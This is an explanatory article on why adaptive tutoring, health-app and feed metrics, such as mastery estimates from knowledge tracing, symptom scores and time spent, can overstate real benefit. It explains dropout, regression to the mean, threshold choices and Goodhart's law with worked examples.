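# When an AI system's own progress metrics are the only evidence that it works

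## What are an AI system's own progress metrics?

An adaptive system is software that changes what it shows each user based on data it collects from that user. For example, a tutoring program might choose the next exercise, a health app the next piece of advice, and a video service the next clip. The company can also add up the data behind these choices to report how many skills its pupils mastered, how far its users' symptoms fell, or how long people watched. Schools, insurers and investors then use these totals to judge whether the product works, often with little other evidence.

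A tutoring program's dashboard typically shows a teacher which skills each pupil has mastered so far. i-Ready, an American program, tests pupils in reading and mathematics and assigns lessons to match the result. Its scores are also used outside the classroom. *Winter i-Ready Report* (2026), a set of slides for one school board's curriculum committee, sets a goal of more than half the pupils at or above the national midpoint. It shows 73.6% of pupils in grades 5 to 8 (roughly ages 10 to 14) reaching that midpoint in reading, and 77.4% on target in mathematics. An outside evaluator would use a test the company did not write, such as the state's annual exam, and compare the results of i-Ready pupils with those of similar pupils who did not use the program.

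A health app for depression might ask users to rate their mood and sleep problems every two weeks, then plot an average score that falls over time. An outside check would test whether people who got the app, including those who deleted it after a few days, ended up better off than similar people who did not get it. For diabetes, an outside check can use HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, an independent American evaluator of health technology, used HbA1c to compare eight widely used diabetes tools with usual care.

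Meta gave investors figures for its video feeds in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026): time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits in a year, and video time on Facebook by 9%. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, called reshares and time spent "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, described the aim as content that "better reflects people's goals and interests". Time spent doesn't reliably measure that, because a person who opens Instagram to answer a friend and looks up an hour later adds sixty minutes to the total. An outside evaluator would ask people afterwards whether they were glad they had spent the time, or would randomly assign some of them a different feed and compare how the two groups slept and felt.

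The builder is the company or team that develops the system and that profits or gains standing if the system appears to work. This includes Meta but not the school board. An internal metric is a measure of success that the system or its builder computes from the system's own data. A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters because it is easier to observe. Media companies mostly rely on engagement, which is any user activity in a system that software can count, such as clicks, minutes spent, replies, and return visits. An independent outcome is a result that matters to the user and that someone measures with an instrument and data the builder does not control.

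An independent measure can still be a proxy. Patients care more about heart attacks and eyesight than about HbA1c, and a state exam only samples what a pupil can do. An internal metric is also sometimes close to what the user wants. For somebody who just wants to get through a train journey, minutes happily watched may be pretty much the outcome.

### How a metric can depend on the system it measures

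An internal metric can depend on the system through its data, its scoring or its owner's interests. In practice, it may do so in one way but not the others, so it helps to check each separately.

A figure depends on the system's data when it is based only on what happened inside the product. That record stops when the user leaves, so the maker of a depression app has no ratings from people after they delete it, whether they got better or worse.

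A tutoring program moves a pupil on from fractions once its statistical model estimates that the pupil's skill is high enough, and the dashboard shows the same estimate as mastery. If the estimate is wrong, the lesson plan and the dashboard are both wrong, and comparing them will not expose the error. Teachers can compare the dashboard with their own view of the pupil, and some of them distrust what it shows. Langreo (2024) described a study by foundry10, an education research organization, which concluded that adaptive tools help teachers work more efficiently, but that doubts about the reliability of the data make the tools harder to use well.

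An AI system's owner gains from a good result, which can influence what it reports even when no one is dishonest. Someone has to choose which of many figures goes into the press release, over what period and for which users, and a company tends to make choices that flatter it.

| Figure | Data from inside the system? | Scored by the system's own model? | Does its owner gain from a good result? |
|---|---|---|---|
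| Skills mastered in a tutoring program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symptom ratings in a health app, with a published scoring key | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minutes watched in a video feed | Yes | No, a plain count | Yes |
| HbA1c from an outside laboratory, as the app's maker reports it | No | No | Yes |
| State exam results, as university researchers analyze them | No | No | Little or nothing |

Education Week (2025) reported national results from i-Ready's own test, covering more than 11 million pupils in reading and 13 million in mathematics. The share of pupils meeting grade-level benchmarks had been flat since spring 2023. The company supplied both the data and the scoring. This is hardly good advertising, which makes the result somewhat more credible, but a company that sells catch-up lessons is not obviously hurt by news that pupils are still behind. The figure also measures only how pupils are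 doing and doesn't show whether i-Ready helped them.

On that last question, the company can point to outside work. *i-Ready Associated with Higher Reading and Math Achievement* (2026), an announcement by i-Ready's maker, Curriculum Associates, publicized a federally funded study in which Georgia State University researchers compared i-Ready users with similar pupils on external standardized tests. The company did not control the outcome measure, scoring or analysis, but it did choose what to put in the announcement, which stresses results for pupils who used the program "as recommended", about 30 to 49 minutes per subject per week. A worked example below shows why that phrase matters.

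A figure that fails on all three counts can still be accurate. McGraw Hill, the textbook publisher, told investors that about 2.6 million students had generated 63 million "learning interactions" with its AI Reader tool by July 2026, or roughly 24 each. There is no particular reason to doubt that figure, but despite its label, it measures how much students used the tool rather than what they learned.

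*Assessment of the education technology market in England* (Bolibruchova, Hugill and colleagues, 2026) used records of logins and active time from a group of schools under one management. It separated what the schools had paid for from what pupils and staff opened, since a school can pay for a tool that is little used. It also warned that usage patterns for personalized learning tools "do not indicate impact on learning outcomes or effectiveness".

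A false figure needs a different remedy from a true figure that readers mistake for a measure of something else. If a bug makes the software log an idle browser tab as study time, an auditor with access to the records can find the bug and correct the total. If the total is right but readers misinterpret it, an audit doesn't help, and someone has to measure what readers thought the total measured.

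### Effect size, randomized trials and intention-to-treat

Researchers who do measure whether a system works usually report an effect size, which is the difference in outcomes between people who got the treatment and people who did not, measured in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread. On a test with the usual bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of pupils score within one SD of the average. An effect of 0.5 SD would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, and an effect of 0.05 SD to the 52nd. Reporting results in SDs lets people compare studies that used different tests.

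Suppose a school district has 200 pupils and offers a tutoring program to 100 of them. At the end of the year, all 200 take the same outside test, on which one standard deviation (SD) is 20 points. Of the 100 pupils offered the program, 20 reach the recommended dosage (the amount of use, usually in minutes or lessons a week) and average 70 points. The other 80 barely open the program and average 60. The company can truthfully report that pupils who used the program as recommended scored 10 points, or 0.5 SD, higher than the 80 who didn't.

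Those 20 pupils selected themselves. They may be keener or have quieter homes, and might have done well without the program. A randomized trial deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the offer. If the district drew its 100 names by lottery, the pupils without the offer should include about as many keen ones. Any later gap between the two groups, beyond what luck would produce, then comes from the offer.

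Suppose the group without the offer averages 61 and the group with the offer averages 62 (20 pupils at 70 and 80 at 60). Offering the program therefore raised scores by 1 point, or 0.05 SD. This is the intention-to-treat result, which counts everyone who received the offer, including those who barely used the program.

The same numbers also give an estimate for the pupils who did the work. If the program did nothing for the 80 who barely opened it, the whole gain came from the other 20. An average gain of 1 point across 100 pupils is a total of 100 points, or an average of 5 points (0.25 SD) for those 20. Half of their 10-point lead would then have come from the program, and they would have had the other half anyway.

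A district deciding whether to buy the program for everybody needs the 0.05 figure. A parent who will make sure their child completes the minutes may care more about the 0.25. The 0.5 correctly describes the difference between two groups of pupils, but it doesn't measure a causal effect.

In a real trial, chance differences between groups this small would hide a 1-point gap. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD at the usual significance level, a simple trial needs more than 6,000 pupils in each group, although good data on where pupils started can reduce that number. Low use therefore makes sound trials expensive, because they need many pupils to detect such a small average effect.

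Real figures can also depend on which users are counted. Education Next's *The Practice Problem* describes a 2022 study of 99 school districts by Khan Academy, which runs a free practice platform. The study reported an effect size of 0.26 standard deviations (SD) for students who used the program for the recommended 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of students did. If the rest gained nothing, the average gain across all students would be about 0.01 SD, even if the software caused the whole 0.26 SD. Similarly, Meta reported over 80% retention for "Shape Your Feed", a Facebook feature that gives users more control over their recommendations, but that percentage covered only users who engage with the feature, not everyone who saw it.

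### How common these systems are

Good counts of adaptive systems are scarce, and most surveys cover something broader. In American schools, about 80% of pupils use computers or tablets, up from about 50% before the pandemic, according to RAND's *As Classrooms Go Digital, Are Educators Ready?* (2026). One in three teachers RAND surveyed said their school or district requires mostly or entirely digital materials. *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), from CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, is more relevant. It reports that 41% of districts have AI initiatives for instructional platforms. Curriculum Associates says it reaches more than 17 million students.

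Bolibruchova and colleagues counted 1,123 education technology companies across the UK, with a combined yearly turnover of about £6.5 billion. The 74 that specialize in personalized learning took in £77 million but attracted £187 million of investment. Investors seem to expect these companies to grow.

In health care, about three in four US adults told KFF's *Health Tracking Poll* (2025) that they had used a health care app or website in the past year. Many of those are portals for test results and appointments, which don't adapt to the user, and the poll left out fitness apps. Other surveys come closer to measuring self-tracking. Rock Health's *What's your score?* found that 57% of adults own a wearable or connected health device, and Fierce Healthcare's *71% of US adults use health-related apps, 64% devices* reports a survey in which about half of respondents tracked biometrics, physical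 activity or sleep. Chatbots are newer, and in KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), 32% of adults said they turn to AI for health information and 16% had used it for mental health in the past year.

Recommender feeds reach far more people than any of these. Meta counts 3.6 billion people who use at least one of its apps each day, though not all of them come for a feed, since the total includes the messaging service WhatsApp. This count is also an internal metric, because Meta supplies it, as it does the figures for time spent.

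### Why the builder's figures are often all there is

Internal metrics take almost no extra work to produce. A tutoring program has to estimate each pupil's skill to choose the next exercise, and a feed has to log what people watch to choose the next clip, so measuring success takes only one more query on existing data. The figures are also available immediately, and at large scale they are extremely precise. Meta attributed a 0.15% rise in the number of sessions to a single change in how it ranks Instagram videos. A survey of users' well-being could not detect an effect that small, let alone in time to decide whether to release the ranking change.

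Outside evidence takes longer to produce than a company's own metrics. The Georgia State researchers followed nearly 28,000 pupils in 131 schools over two school years, and their study appeared in June 2026. To rate eight diabetes tools, the Peterson Health Technology Institute reviewed more than 1,100 articles, including 120 submitted by the companies. No one will do that much work for each of the thousand or so British education companies. Schools in England told Bolibruchova and colleagues that they rely on informal evidence when choosing products, and once a product is in place, inconsistent data from suppliers makes its long-term impact hard to assess. A two-year study cannot yet exist for software that launched this year, so a school that wants to buy it now has the builder's numbers and whatever it can learn from its own trial.

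## How does an adaptive system compute its own progress figures?

A tutoring program can record whether a pupil got an exercise right, but it has to estimate whether the pupil knows the skill, because pupils sometimes mistype an answer when they can add fractions or guess correctly when they can't.

Bayesian knowledge tracing is the classic way to make this estimate. For each pupil and each skill, the software keeps a probability that the pupil has learned the skill, and revises it after every answer. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes how this worked in a program that taught university students to code. Bayesian knowledge tracing is still the most widely used method of its kind, according to the teaching notes *KT Learning Lab 1*.

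### Bayesian knowledge tracing, step by step

The method needs four numbers for each skill:

- the starting probability: the chance that a pupil already knows the skill before the first exercise
- the learning rate: the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill picks it up during one exercise
- the slip rate: the chance that a pupil who knows the skill gets an exercise wrong anyway
- the guess rate: the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill gets an exercise right anyway

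Builders typically estimate these four numbers from earlier pupils' answers and then use the same values for everyone. After each new answer, the system runs a short calculation, which *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) gives in full. The current estimate is p, the slip rate is s, the guess rate is g and the learning rate is t.

- After a right answer, p becomes p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g].
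- After a wrong answer, p becomes ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)].
- In both cases the software then adds t(1 − p), using the new p, because the pupil may have learned something from the exercise.

Suppose the starting probability is 0.3, the learning rate 0.1, the slip rate 0.1 and the guess rate 0.2. Out of 100 pupils, 30 know the skill, and 27 of them get the first exercise right. Of the 70 who don't, 14 guess correctly. So 27 of the 41 right answers (66%) come from pupils who knew the skill. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 34%, so the estimate for a pupil who gets the first exercise right rises from 0.30 to 0.69.

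A second right answer raises the estimate to 0.92 and a third raises it to 0.98. A mistake on the third exercise would have lowered it to 0.63.

Corbett and Anderson's tutor treated a skill as mastered once the estimated probability that the pupil knew it reached 0.95, and many programs have used the same threshold. A pupil at 0.98 is above it, so the software moves on to another skill and the dashboard counts one more as mastered.

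Now suppose the program gives hints that help pupils get answers right without knowing the skill, so that the true guess rate is 0.4. The same three right answers are then weaker evidence:

| | Estimate if the guess rate is 0.2 | Estimate if the guess rate is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first exercise | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After one right answer | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| After two | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| After three | 0.98 | 0.89 |

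The software still assumes 0.2, so it computes 0.98 and the dashboard shows the skill as mastered in both cases. That estimate implies that about 17 of every 1,000 pupils with this record haven't learned the skill, but the real number would be about 114. With the correct guess rate, the software would have required a fourth right answer before passing the pupil.

Many programs guard against this. *KT Learning Lab 1* notes that usually only the first attempt at each exercise counts, and that a request for help is normally scored as a wrong answer. In such a program, a hint lowers the estimate. But the software can't penalize help it doesn't record, such as a classmate's answer or a chatbot open in another tab.

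Refitting the guess rate to fresh data would help, but builders often cap that rate. They do this because a right answer lowers the estimate if the guess and slip rates add up to more than 1. The code for Cognitive Tutor, a family of American mathematics programs, capped the guess rate at 0.3. Software with that cap can't represent a true rate of 0.4, however much data it has.

### Where the mastery threshold sits

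Some programs have used thresholds of 0.8 or 0.9, and the choice affects how much mastery they report. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, applied Bayesian knowledge tracing to chat logs from Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils in several African countries use over WhatsApp. They calculated that about 70% of lessons would count as ending in mastery at a threshold of 0.98, 74% at 0.95 and 79% at 0.8. A company could therefore raise its mastery figure by about nine percentage points by lowering the threshold from 0.98 to 0.8, even if pupils' answers stayed the same.

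Some evidence supports a strict threshold. Pupils who finished a lesson at 0.98 or above got 83% of the next lesson's questions right, against 69% for those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98. Most of that gap seems to reflect differences between pupils and between problems, since it shrank to about 4 points once Zhang and colleagues allowed for those. The next lesson is also part of Rori, so this comparison can help a builder choose a threshold but can't show how pupils would do outside Rori.

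The calculation also ignores the passage of time. Corbett and Anderson's model assumes no forgetting, so although a wrong answer can lower the estimate, a pupil who mastered fractions in May still counts as having mastered them in September, after a summer without practice.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

Corbett and Anderson tested their own tutor on 25 students. It predicted performance on the exercises fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 between predicted and actual accuracy across 203 steps. The tutor kept setting extra exercises until every student reached at least 0.95 on every rule. If they had all mastered the material, the number of exercises each had needed shouldn't have mattered much on the quiz at the end, but students who had needed more did worse (a correlation of −0.44).

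One explanation is that the tutor used the same learning rate for everyone, so it overestimated how much slow learners picked up from each exercise. Corbett and Anderson also pointed out that the quiz used a different coding environment, and that students who learn fast in the tutor may study harder for quizzes. With 25 students, it's hard to tell which of these explanations is right.

A more basic worry is that pupils' answers may not pin down the four numbers at all. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, gave three sets of numbers that all predict the same curve of right answers as a class practices:

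| Know the skill at the start | Guess rate | Slip rate | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 36% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Each set predicts that about 53% of pupils will get the first exercise right, and their predictions for later exercises also match. But the sets imply very different levels of knowledge. By Beck and Chang's count, pupils need 24 rounds of practice to reach mastery if nobody guesses correctly, and 32 if the guess rate is 0.53.

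Later researchers narrowed this problem. Van de Sande showed that it arises when someone fits the model to the class average. An individual pupil's record, if it contains both right and wrong answers, depends on all four numbers separately. In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) agree that the data can identify the numbers under mild conditions. The problem they see is that the best-fitting numbers sometimes contradict the intended meanings of knowing, guessing and slipping. In *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024) write that the usual fitting algorithm can still return several workable sets of numbers in practice.

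Beck and Chang overstated the theoretical problem, but their practical warning holds up better. They also fitted two versions of the model to records from 360 children using a reading tutor, one starting from rough assumptions about how children learn words and one without them. The two versions predicted the children's reading about equally well, with AUC scores of 0.620 and 0.614 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet the version with the assumptions implied that children need 16 encounters to master the word "Rome", and the other implied 5,306. Builders often cite predictive accuracy as evidence that their estimates are sound, but here accuracy was almost the same for a sensible estimate and a ridiculous one.

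### Pupils who game the hints

Pupils also get right answers by exploiting the software's feedback and help instead of thinking about the material. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) called this "gaming the system". A pupil might click for help until the tutor gives the answer, or type 1, 2, 3, 4 until the tutor accepts one.

Observers watched 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 use a tutor on scatterplots, 20 seconds at a time. Gaming took up only 3% of the time, and about a quarter of the pupils ever did it. The eight who did it most scored 44% on a test afterwards, against 78% for pupils never seen gaming. Some of that gap existed beforehand, since the eight had started with very little knowledge, but pupils who started equally low and didn't game still scored 68%. With only eight heavy gamers, the difference between 44% and 68% could be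 chance (p = 0.10), and a pupil who has given up on mathematics may both game more and learn less.

In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) inserted simulated gaming into real tutoring records, trained several kinds of tracing model on the result, and tested the models on clean records. Simulated random guessing, which mostly adds wrong answers, cut AUC by about 15% on average. Simulated hint abuse, which adds right answers that pupils didn't earn, cut it by less than 2%.

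Liu and colleagues measured only predictions, but they expect tutors to wrongly conclude that some students who abuse hints have mastered skills. If they are right, a builder who monitors the model's accuracy could easily miss the kind of gaming most likely to inflate the mastery count.

### What newer tutors use

Bayesian knowledge tracing predicts students' answers less accurately than newer methods. Zhang and colleagues say that products such as Rori still use it because teachers can understand its estimates.

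Neural knowledge tracing replaces the four numbers with a neural network trained on many pupils' answer histories to predict a pupil's next answer. *UNVaMP*, by Cook, Zerouali and colleagues at the education company Amplify, notes that such models can produce erratic estimates and that few output a readable measure of what a pupil knows. Their system penalizes sudden jumps in its estimates, and one version gives a separate proficiency score for each skill with only a small loss of accuracy. This should make a dashboard more usable. But the smoothness comes partly from the penalty, so a steadily rising line isn't in itself evidence that the pupil learned steadily.

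General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, have so far been poor substitutes for tracing models on ordinary exercises. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) found that small specialized models predicted pupils' answers better than language models did, at a tiny fraction of the cost. (Several of the researchers work for Eedi, a mathematics platform.) *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) reports that a language model's mastery estimates fluctuated over time even after extra training for the task, while a neural tracing model's estimates changed gradually.

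Conversation is a different matter, because much of the evidence is in what the pupil writes. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, gave a language model the original question and the conversation so far, and asked it for a one-word judgment of the pupil's ability. They measured how much more strongly the model favored the word "GOOD" than "BAD", and used the difference as an ability score. They scored the difficulty of the tutor's next question in the same way, using "HARD" and "EASY". The probability of a right answer then depends on ability minus difficulty:

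probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a is a number learned from the data that sets how sharply the probability changes with the gap. Huang and colleagues trained the language model so that these probabilities matched whether pupils went on to answer correctly.

The method predicted 64% of responses correctly in real tutoring conversations, against 62% for the best of the older neural methods. In a second set of conversations it scored 69% against 60%, but the pupils in that set were played by GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. In both sets, a language model decided which responses counted as correct. Single answers are hard to predict, so 64% doesn't mean the method is bad, but it's a weak basis for telling a teacher what a particular child has mastered.

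Many chat tutors may have no explicit estimate of what the learner knows. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra et al., 2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutoring and found that only 20 explicitly modeled the learner's knowledge and only 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. Without an estimate of knowledge, a builder mostly has activity to report, such as the "learning interactions" that McGraw Hill counts.

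### How a health app computes improvement

A health app can ask its users how they are. Many depression apps use the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire with nine questions about the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27, and higher totals mean worse symptoms. Clinicians often treat a score of 10 or more as probable depression and a drop of 5 points as a meaningful improvement.

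The scoring key is public, but the company still has to decide how to turn the scores into an improvement figure. Suppose a user scores 16 on joining, then 13, 9 and 12 at later check-ins. Comparing her first score with her latest gives a drop of 4 points, which is too small to count as a meaningful improvement. Comparing her first score with her lowest gives a drop of 7, which does count, and the 9 is also below the cutoff for depression. If the company reports the share of users whose score fell at all, she counts as a success under either comparison.

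To get a figure for its website, the company then averages the change across users or counts the share who pass a threshold. It can only include people with at least two scores, which leaves out those who quit early. People who joined during an especially bad spell would often have improved anyway.

Daily check-ins leave the app more room for choice. An app might ask people to rate their mood from 1 to 5, then compare the latest week's average with the first week's. There is no published standard for interpreting a rise from 2.8 to 3.3. The app also chooses when to ask. If it switches from asking first thing in the morning to asking straight after a breathing exercise, the average may well rise even if nobody's week has gone any better.

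### How a feed scores posts, and how companies test the feed

Each time someone opens a feed, the software gathers posts it could show and predicts how likely that person is to like, comment on, share or hide each one. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post, and puts the posts with the highest totals near the top.

Say the software predicts a 20% chance that a user will like a cousin's wedding photo and a 2% chance that she will comment on it. For a neighborhood argument about parking, it predicts a 5% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a comment. If likes and comments have equal weight, the photo ranks higher, with a score of 0.22 to the argument's 0.13. If a comment counts ten times as much as a like, the argument ranks higher, by 0.85 to 0.40. The company's choice of weights reverses the ranking, even though the predictions are the same. In the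 ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

Companies usually judge a change to the weights with an A/B test. They randomly assign some users to the new ranking, leave others on the old one, and compare what the two groups do over the following days or weeks. This is a randomized trial, often with millions of people, so it can detect very small effects. It also exposes bad predictions, such as when the software predicts far more comments than users post. A tutoring system's mastery estimate gets no comparable check unless pupils take a separate test.

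Suppose the company gives comments more weight and finds that users who get the new ranking write 2% more of them. Because users were assigned at random, the company can safely say that the new ranking caused the increase. But it changed the ranking to get more comments, so the result mostly confirms that the software works as designed. To learn whether people were glad they had the argument about parking, the company would have to ask both groups.

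## Why can the reported figure rise when the outcome does not?

A depression app can honestly and correctly report that its users' depression scores fell by several points even if it helped no one. Some users would have felt better anyway, and others left before they could report that they felt no better. The reported improvement can overstate the benefit even more once the company uses it to decide what to change in the app, because a change can raise the figure without helping users.

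### People sign up when they feel worst

Regression to the mean occurs when unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by ones closer to the average. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, warn that it can make natural variation look like real change. A very bad score usually reflects both how a person generally is and whatever made that fortnight worse than most, which often passes.

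Suppose the people an app might reach average 10 on the PHQ-9, the 27-point depression questionnaire, and that two scores taken a few weeks apart have a correlation of 0.6. (At 1, everyone would keep the same distance from the average. At 0, the first score would predict nothing about the second.) Someone who joins at 16 is 6 points above the average, and people like her will on average keep 0.6 of that distance:

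expected next score = 10 + 0.6 × (16 − 10) = 13.6

That is a fall of 2.4 points without treatment. The formula assumes that scores are equally spread out on both occasions. If they aren't, the 0.6 has to be multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* explains this using the heights of parents and children.

Individual scores will scatter around 13.6. If they follow a bell curve and the standard deviation across the whole population is 5.5, roughly 30% of the people who join at 16 will drop by at least 5 points, enough to count as a meaningful improvement. So an app that did nothing could truthfully report this improvement rate.

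Regression to the mean can be larger than the standard formula predicts. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, looked at 118 people in the untreated control group of a health-coaching study, who rated their physical health twice, three months apart. The 34 with the worst ratings went from 36.7 to 44.9 on a 100-point scale, a gain that a coaching program could have presented as a success, while the rest stayed about the same. The formula had predicted a gain of only 3.4 points, because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve and these didn't. With so few people, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 12 points.

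The telltale sign of regression to the mean is that high measurements fall and low ones rise. Linden shows this with the medical costs of chronically ill people during two years when no program was running. Costs for the most expensive fifth of patients fell from between $20,000 and $27,000 a year to between $7,000 and $10,000, while costs for the least expensive fifth rose from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. A program for the most expensive patients would have appeared very successful even if it had no effect. Companies that enroll only people above some cutoff don't see the low measurements rise, so a buyer should ask for several measurements from before each person joined. According to Linden, commercial disease-management companies long argued for evaluation without a control group, even though they recognized that regression to the mean would make their results look better.

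### People who leave drop out of the average

Suppose 100 people start using the app. Thirty stay and improve by 6 points, and the other 70 leave without changing. The dashboard can only average the score changes of people who answered twice, so it shows an improvement of 6 points. The true average for all 100 is (30 × 6 + 70 × 0) / 100 = 1.8 points.

The zero for the leavers is a guess, and the true average depends heavily on it. If the 70 got worse by 2 points each, the true average would be 0.4. If they improved as much as everyone else, perhaps because they felt better and no longer needed the app, the dashboard's 6 would be right. We can't tell from the app's records which of these happened.

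Paradym is an app for emotional well-being. *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App* (Metaxa, Liverpool and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author affiliated with the company, reports that 3,237 users took at least one of the app's questionnaires and 787 came back to take another. Depression scores among those who returned fell by 1.26 points on average. If nobody else's score changed, the average fall across all 3,237 users would be about 0.3 points.

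Regression to the mean could also explain the fall of 1.26. Users started at an average of 9.85. If people like them usually score about 6.7, and first and later scores have a correlation of 0.6, the average would fall by the same amount without treatment. Nobody knows whether 6.7 is their usual score. Metaxa and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the improvement to the app, but they still describe their results as positive evidence for its effectiveness.

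Dropout distorts the reported figure most when poor results cause it. Chin, Keum and colleagues (2016) point out in *Successful weight reduction and maintenance by using a smartphone application* that people in earlier trials tended to stop using a weight-loss app if they weren't losing enough early on. Their study found that 77.9% of 35,921 users of the app Noom lost weight, but it counted only people who had recorded data at least twice a month for six months. They don't know what share of all users met that condition. It may well have been small, since another study of Noom users, *Weight Loss Trajectories and Related Factors*, excluded 58,635 of 71,922 eligible people (82%) because they hadn't completed the program.

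The average on a dashboard can improve even when no one's score changes. If 50 users score 8 and 50 score 16 on a scale where higher is worse, the average is 12. If 40 of the higher-scoring users then quit, the average falls to 9.3. Readers can detect this by checking how many people the first and last averages include, and whether the people who stayed had the same starting scores as those who left.

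### Improvement that would have happened anyway

Even if no users leave and none joined at a low point, they may improve for reasons unrelated to the product. Depression often lifts with time, and pupils who use a tutoring program also have teachers. If pupils in a district normally gain 20 points on a reading scale over a year, and those using the program gain 23, at most 3 of those points are due to the program. A company that reports "23 points of growth" is including the 20 that pupils normally gain.

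Medisafe, an app that reminds people to take their medicines, shows how large this share can be. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Adherence app 'has no impact on blood pressure control'* describes a trial that randomly assigned 411 people with uncontrolled high blood pressure to use the app or not. After 12 weeks, systolic pressure (the upper of the two readings) had fallen by 10.6 mmHg in the app group and by 10.1 mmHg in the group without it. Medisafe lets users enter their readings, so a company working only from the app's records could have reported the 10.6 mmHg fall without knowing that people improved almost as much without the app.

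The difference of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. HealthDay's *Smartphone app may up medication adherence in HTN* (2018) gives a range from 3.7 in the app's favor to 2.7 against it. Everyone needed high blood pressure to join the trial, so regression to the mean probably contributed to the fall in both groups. The researchers suggest that taking regular readings may also have helped the control group.

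People with the app said they took their medicines more reliably, so a company that reported adherence would have had a real improvement from a randomized trial to show. But the gain in adherence didn't lead to a detectable improvement in blood pressure. The researchers thought the gain may have been too small, or the trial too short.

*Text Messaging to Improve Hypertension Medication Adherence in African Americans* reports a similar pattern from two small trials of a text-message program. Systolic blood pressure fell by 12.6 mmHg with the program and 11.3 mmHg with usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

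This problem is fairly easy to recognize, because the report includes how much users improved but not how much similar people improved without the product. Another warning sign is that people who barely opened the app improved as much as everyone else.

### What happens when a company optimizes the figure

Goodhart's law applies once the company chooses lessons, messages or rankings to push its figure up, rather than just reading it. The popular form of the law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

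Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a reported figure can rise when the outcome does not. In each, pressure on a proxy that the company can observe weakens the proxy's relationship to a goal that it can't observe directly. Several can occur at once, but they need different remedies.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the option with the highest proxy score favors options that got lucky. Say a tutoring company tries 50 versions of a lesson on small groups of pupils and keeps the one with the best quiz results. If luck accounts for half the variation between versions, a version that scored 10 points above average is only about 5 points better. This is regression to the mean, and the company can detect it by repeating the test and checking whether the winner's lead shrinks.

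Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with an inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest of the four to handle, since a company can discount the winner's score in advance. The lesson the company picks is usually still better than average, but by less than the company thinks.

Rare but very large measurement errors make the problem worse. Minutes watched are mostly about right, but a phone left playing overnight adds eight hours. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher figure goes with a worse outcome among the top readings. If a video service studied its highest viewing totals to learn what people love, most of those totals might come from people who had fallen asleep.

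The extremal variant arises when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Suppose the users of an exercise app run for up to 60 minutes a day, and each extra 10 minutes is associated with one more point on a well-being scale. Extrapolating to 120 minutes predicts a gain of 12 points. But if each 10 minutes beyond the first hour lowers the score by a point through injury and exhaustion, the actual gain is 6 − 6 = 0. If the app kept raising its targets until users ran for 120 minutes, it would report that running time had doubled, while all the benefit had disappeared. A reader can catch this by comparing how much users now run with how much people ran in the study that the company cites. If users now run far more, the study is weak evidence that the app works.

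The causal variant occurs when the company changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Keen pupils finish more lessons and also do better in exams, so lessons completed may predict exam results quite well. If the company then cuts each lesson in half, a pupil who used to finish 10 lessons a month finishes 20 in the same study time, and the figure doubles without any extra learning. Lowering a mastery threshold works the same way.

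Such interventions can also be well meant. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. The pupils may do better on two different tests, but scores on one will then predict scores on the other less well. The usual sign of the causal variant is a jump in the figure just after a product change, with no matching change in results that someone else measures.

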